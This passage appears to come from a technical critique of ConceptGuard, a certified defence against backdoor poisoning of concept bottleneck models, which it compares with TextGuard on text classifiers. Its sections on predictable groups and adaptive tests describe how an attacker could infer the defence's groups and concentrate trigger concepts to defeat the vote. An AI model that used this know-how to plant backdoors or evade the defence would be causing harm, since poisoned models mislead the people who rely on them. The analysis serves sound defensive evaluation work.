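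The accuracies of the four clean CUB base classifiers give a rough idea of the missing certified accuracy. All four can be right on at most 77.61% of photographs, and would all be right on only 38% if their errors were independent. Unanimous votes are certified against a one-concept trigger, and so are 3–1 votes where the dissenting vote goes to a class with a larger index than the winner. The certified accuracy for a one-concept trigger could therefore be far below the ensemble's ordinary accuracy of 83.03%. For a two-concept trigger, it would be zero for photographs of every species except class 0.

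### Trying every set of corrupted groups

The first theorem treats each photograph separately, as if the attacker could corrupt the tail group for one photograph and the eye group for the next. Because a fixed trigger affects the same groups in every photograph, the second theorem gives a higher certified accuracy.

The defender picks a set J of groups that the attacker might control, and assumes that all of them vote for whichever rival is most dangerous. The prediction y is safe if

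$$N_y - \sum_{j \in J} \mathbb{1}[f^j = y] \;\geq\; \max_{l \neq y}\Big(N_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l] + \sum_{j \in J} \mathbb{1}[f^j \neq l]\Big)$$

Here fʲ is the vote of group j without a trigger. The left side counts the votes for y from groups outside J. The right side is the most votes a rival could get, plus one if the rival would win a tie. For every possible J of the given size, the defender calculates the share of photographs that are correct and safe, then reports the lowest share.

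Suppose four photographs show crows, and on each one a different group mistakenly votes "albatross".

| Group with the mistake | Safe if the attacker controls bill | Eye | Wing | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eye | No | Yes | No | No |
| Wing | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tail | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the four predictions is individually certified against a one-concept trigger, because each has a group whose corruption would force a tie. But whichever group the attacker controls, one of the four stays unchanged, so the joint certificate gives 25%.

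The joint certificate gives a modest gain on real data. Pei and colleagues used both certificates on the hate-speech data with seven groups in TextGuard, the earlier defence that splits a text's words into groups. The joint certificate raised certified accuracy from 61.4% to 64.2% for one trigger word, from 33.3% to 40.0% for two and from 10.8% to 15.3% for three.

The joint certificate can't extend the guarantee to larger triggers, because an attacker who controls half the groups can always force a tie, and class 0 wins every tie. The calculation also becomes impractical with many groups. The number of possible sets of corrupted groups to check is four for one corrupted group out of four, 15 for two out of six, and about 269 billion for 20 out of 41.

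The pseudocode for this calculation in the ConceptGuard preprint divides the running result by the number of test photographs after every set J, so a literal implementation would wrongly return a figure close to zero.

### False class labels reach every group

Both theorems assume that a group without a trigger concept votes as it would have without the attack. Whether this is true depends on what "without the attack" means. Lai and colleagues describe the comparison data as the original dataset without trigger injection, which most readers would take to mean the clean data.

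With a one-concept trigger, "tail is striped", and a 5% injection rate on CUB, the attacker edits about 300 records. Only the tail group's copy of the training set contains altered concept labels, but all four copies contain the 300 false class labels. The bill classifier therefore trains on 300 other birds labelled "albatross" alongside 30 real albatrosses, so its vote on a given crow may change even though no bill concept has.

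An extreme case shows that the theorem cannot hold if the comparison data is clean. The formula for σ does not include the injection rate. If the attacker labels every training photograph "albatross" and alters a single concept, all four base classifiers would learn to answer "albatross" for every bird. Yet a photograph on which four clean classifiers agreed on "crow" has a certified size of 1.5, so the theorem would guarantee that the poisoned ensemble still answers "crow".

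In the tests, all four CUB base classifiers lost between 4.1 and 5.7 points of clean accuracy at a 5% injection rate. This is consistent with false labels damaging every group, but it doesn't isolate their effect, because a 20-concept trigger probably had concepts in all four groups.

The theorem becomes true if the comparison data combines the attacker's false class labels with the original concept values. A group without a trigger concept then has the same training set under the comparison data as under the poisoned data.

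| Comparison data | Dirty-label poisoning | Clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class labels, original concepts | The proof fails, because every group trains on changed labels | The proof holds |
| The attacker's class labels, original concepts | The proof holds, but the comparison model has already trained on false labels | The proof holds, since both sets of labels are the same |

For the main CAT attacks, the theorem therefore proves only that adding a small concept trigger does not change the ensemble's answer any further. That answer may still differ from a clean model's. If the false labels alone lead the ensemble to call a certain crow an albatross, the certificate can guarantee that it will still call the crow an albatross when the trigger is added.

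False labels alone can create a backdoor. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) describes a relabelling attack on CLIP that does this. In a CBM, such an attack would edit no concept labels, so its trigger size would be zero and the certificate would offer no protection, even if every base classifier learned the same rule.

A defender who has only the suspect training set cannot build either comparison dataset, but can still apply the guarantee to the observed votes. If the winning class leads by enough to have a certified size of two, the same labels without a trigger of up to two concepts would have produced the same class. The defender could therefore attach a certified size to each prediction in use, though it would not cover the effect of the false labels.

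### How TextGuard handles the labels

Pei and colleagues deal with this problem openly. For attacks that change class labels, they build the comparison dataset by relabelling a random share p of the clean training texts as the target class, without adding trigger words. They calculate certified accuracy from classifiers trained on this data. For clean-label attacks, they use the original data.

Their results on the hate-speech data with seven groups show the two kinds of damage separately. All figures are certified accuracies on texts outside the target class.

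| Training texts relabelled | No trigger | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean-label) | 82.9% | 64.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 76.1% | 56.2% | 32.2% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 51.5% | 35.4% | 21.4% | 8.2% |
| 30% | 39.0% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 3.5% |

The "no trigger" column shows that relabelling alone cuts accuracy by more than half when 30% of the labels are changed. A theorem that compared the poisoned model with a clean one would not account for this loss. The effect on CUB would be different because CUB has 200 classes instead of two, but the same calculation would measure it.

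Even these figures depend on which examples the attacker relabels. The theorem requires comparison data that contain the attacker's actual false labels, but Pei and colleagues draw a random set. An attacker who concentrated the false labels on a few kinds of text could do more harm on those texts than the table suggests.

Pei and colleagues also fix the random seed for training, so that the same data always produces the same classifier. The theorem requires this because two networks trained on identical data with different seeds can disagree on a photograph. Lai and colleagues do not mention a fixed seed. Adding one would be easy, although some graphics-card operations would still vary slightly between runs.

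Splitting the training examples into groups, as Levine and Feizi do, would confine each false label to one group but tolerate much less poisoning. Pei and colleagues applied that method to the hate-speech data with 200 base classifiers. For one trigger word, its certified accuracy was 12.4% with 1% of the data poisoned and zero with 10%. TextGuard reached 62.3% and 60.1% at the same two poisoning rates with three classifiers, but its guarantee starts from data that already includes the false labels.

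ConceptGuard's proof has another limit at test time that TextGuard's does not. It covers only triggers written directly into the concept vector, not attacks through images. Every base classifier's encoder takes in the whole photograph, so an altered photograph could change concept scores in groups that contain no trigger concept.

### Attackers who can predict the groups

Lai and colleagues tested ConceptGuard only against CAT and CAT+, neither of which is designed around the groups. An attacker who knows the defence could do better by working out the groups, which ConceptGuard forms from concept names. CUB's attribute list, the embedding methods and the clustering algorithm are all public. The preprint leaves out some settings, so an attacker might not reproduce the groups exactly, but a good guess could be enough to improve the attack.

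Suppose every unaffected base classifier votes for the true class. With four groups, the attacker needs two votes if the target class has a smaller index than the true class, and three if it has a larger one. With six groups, the attacker needs three or four votes, respectively. An ordinary mistake by an unaffected classifier can reduce the number needed.

Two concepts in different groups are therefore the smallest trigger that could defeat a unanimous vote among four groups. Two concepts may not be enough in practice, since small triggers did poorly even against a single CBM. A more realistic worry is an attacker who concentrates a large trigger in just enough groups to win the vote.

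In the AwA tests, the defence failed against CAT+ with five groups but worked well with six, perhaps because the trigger happened to match the five groups. If a chance match can defeat the defence, an attacker who looks for one should succeed more often. Under the threat model in the CAT papers, the attacker can read the whole training set, and so could train a private copy of the ensemble to find out which triggers work.

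The nearest measurement comes from Pei and colleagues, who tested TextGuard against an attacker who knows its word groups and uses three trigger words, each from a different group. On the hate-speech data with seven groups, this raised the attack success rate from 9.7% to 23.2% when the attacker changed class labels, and from 8.7% to 12.7% when the labels stayed correct. They still consider the defence robust because the attack success rates without it were close to 100% on this dataset.

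That result gives little reassurance about ConceptGuard. Three words can reach at most three of the seven groups, so most groups have no trigger word, but a 20-concept trigger can reach all four of ConceptGuard's CUB groups. Pei and colleagues also ran this test on a practical version of TextGuard that splits only suspect words and shows each base classifier the full test text. This version performs better but has no proof. Against the adaptive three-word trigger, it kept 76.8% of texts out of the target class, while the certified version guarantees a correct answer on only 12.3%.

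### Random and secret groups

Assigning concepts to groups at random would help only if the attacker could not learn the assignment. The defender would have to choose the random groups after collecting the training data and keep them secret. Groups assigned by a public hash function are as predictable as groups made by clustering concept names.

Grouping the concepts at random and keeping the groups secret would make it very hard for an attacker to concentrate a large trigger in a few groups. If four groups have 29 concepts each, the chance that 20 trigger concepts all fall in just two of them is less than one in a million. Each group would usually contain about five, and an attacker could not improve on that by studying the concept names.

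Keeping the groups secret would help less against small triggers. Two concepts chosen at random fall in different groups 76% of the time, so an attacker who needs to reach two of the four groups usually can without knowing them. Against large triggers, the defence would still depend on dilution, which worked unevenly in the published tests.

Keeping the groups secret may also be difficult. An insider who can edit the label file might also be able to read the training settings. If the system explains its predictions by listing each group's vote, a user could work out the groups by correcting concepts one at a time and watching which vote changes. The defender could draw new groups at each retraining, but an attacker with access to the current model could still study it until then. A certificate holds even if the attacker knows every group, though only for triggers within its size limit.

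Lai and colleagues tested neither random nor secret groups. Nobody seems to have published an adaptive test of ConceptGuard or any other concept-level defence for CBMs, and the journal version of CAT repeats the grouping defence without such a test. Adaptive tests seem to matter, because attackers have often evaded detectors that look for traces of a backdoor inside ordinary networks when they knew what those detectors relied on. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) describes this pattern, and the final two attacks in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) evaded that paper's own detector.

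### What a fair test would include

A defender should first state what the attacker knows. A test of ConceptGuard should include an attacker who knows the method but not the groups, one who also knows the groups, and one who has a copy of the trained ensemble. All three should use the same injection rate and trigger size, so that any difference in success comes from knowledge of the defence.

The adaptive attack must also work when there is no defence. Otherwise, a low success rate might only mean that the attack was poor. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) is a good example of this check. Its adaptive attacker has the clean dataset and knows the network's architecture. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time without the defence and 0% with it, while clean accuracy rose from 88.23% to 94.49%.

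A defence with several parts needs to be tested with a separate attack on each. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) examines training data with both the suspect model and CLIP, and its adaptive tests include an attack on each. Tests of ConceptGuard would need separate attacks on the grouping, the tie rule and the image encoders.

Several of the open questions need only a pair of runs that differ in one respect.

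| First run | Second run | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training data | False class labels, original concepts | Damage from the labels alone |
| False class labels, original concepts | The same labels with the concept trigger | Effect of the trigger |
| Groups by meaning | Several random groupings of the same number | Whether clustering helps |
| Target class 0 | The same class with the highest index | Effect of the tie rule |
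| Four CBMs with all concepts, voting | Four CBMs with one group each, voting | Effect of splitting the concepts |
| Altered photographs aimed at an unpoisoned ensemble | Altered photographs aimed at the poisoned ensemble | How far the planted rule helps an attack through images |

For every run, the defender should report attack success, accuracy on triggered photographs, the number of trigger concepts in each group and each base classifier's response rate. The defender could also report certified accuracy for triggers of zero, one and two concepts with almost no extra work, since it uses votes from the first two rows of the table.

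Each setting also needs several training runs. At a 17% success rate, CUB's roughly 5,800 test photographs give a standard error of about half a percentage point, but repeated runs of the same undefended attack differed by much more. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) is a useful example to follow. It assumes that the attacker knows the exact detection method, and it tests pools of attacked models, rather than a single model, across several settings of the adaptive attack.

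Finally, the tests should include clean-label poisoning. A defender could expose the main CAT attacks on CUB by counting class labels, so an informed attacker has good reason to leave the labels correct, even though this limits the injection rate. Clean-label poisoning is also the case in which ConceptGuard's theorem compares the poisoned model with a clean one, provided the defender fixes the training seed and the trigger stays within the certified size.
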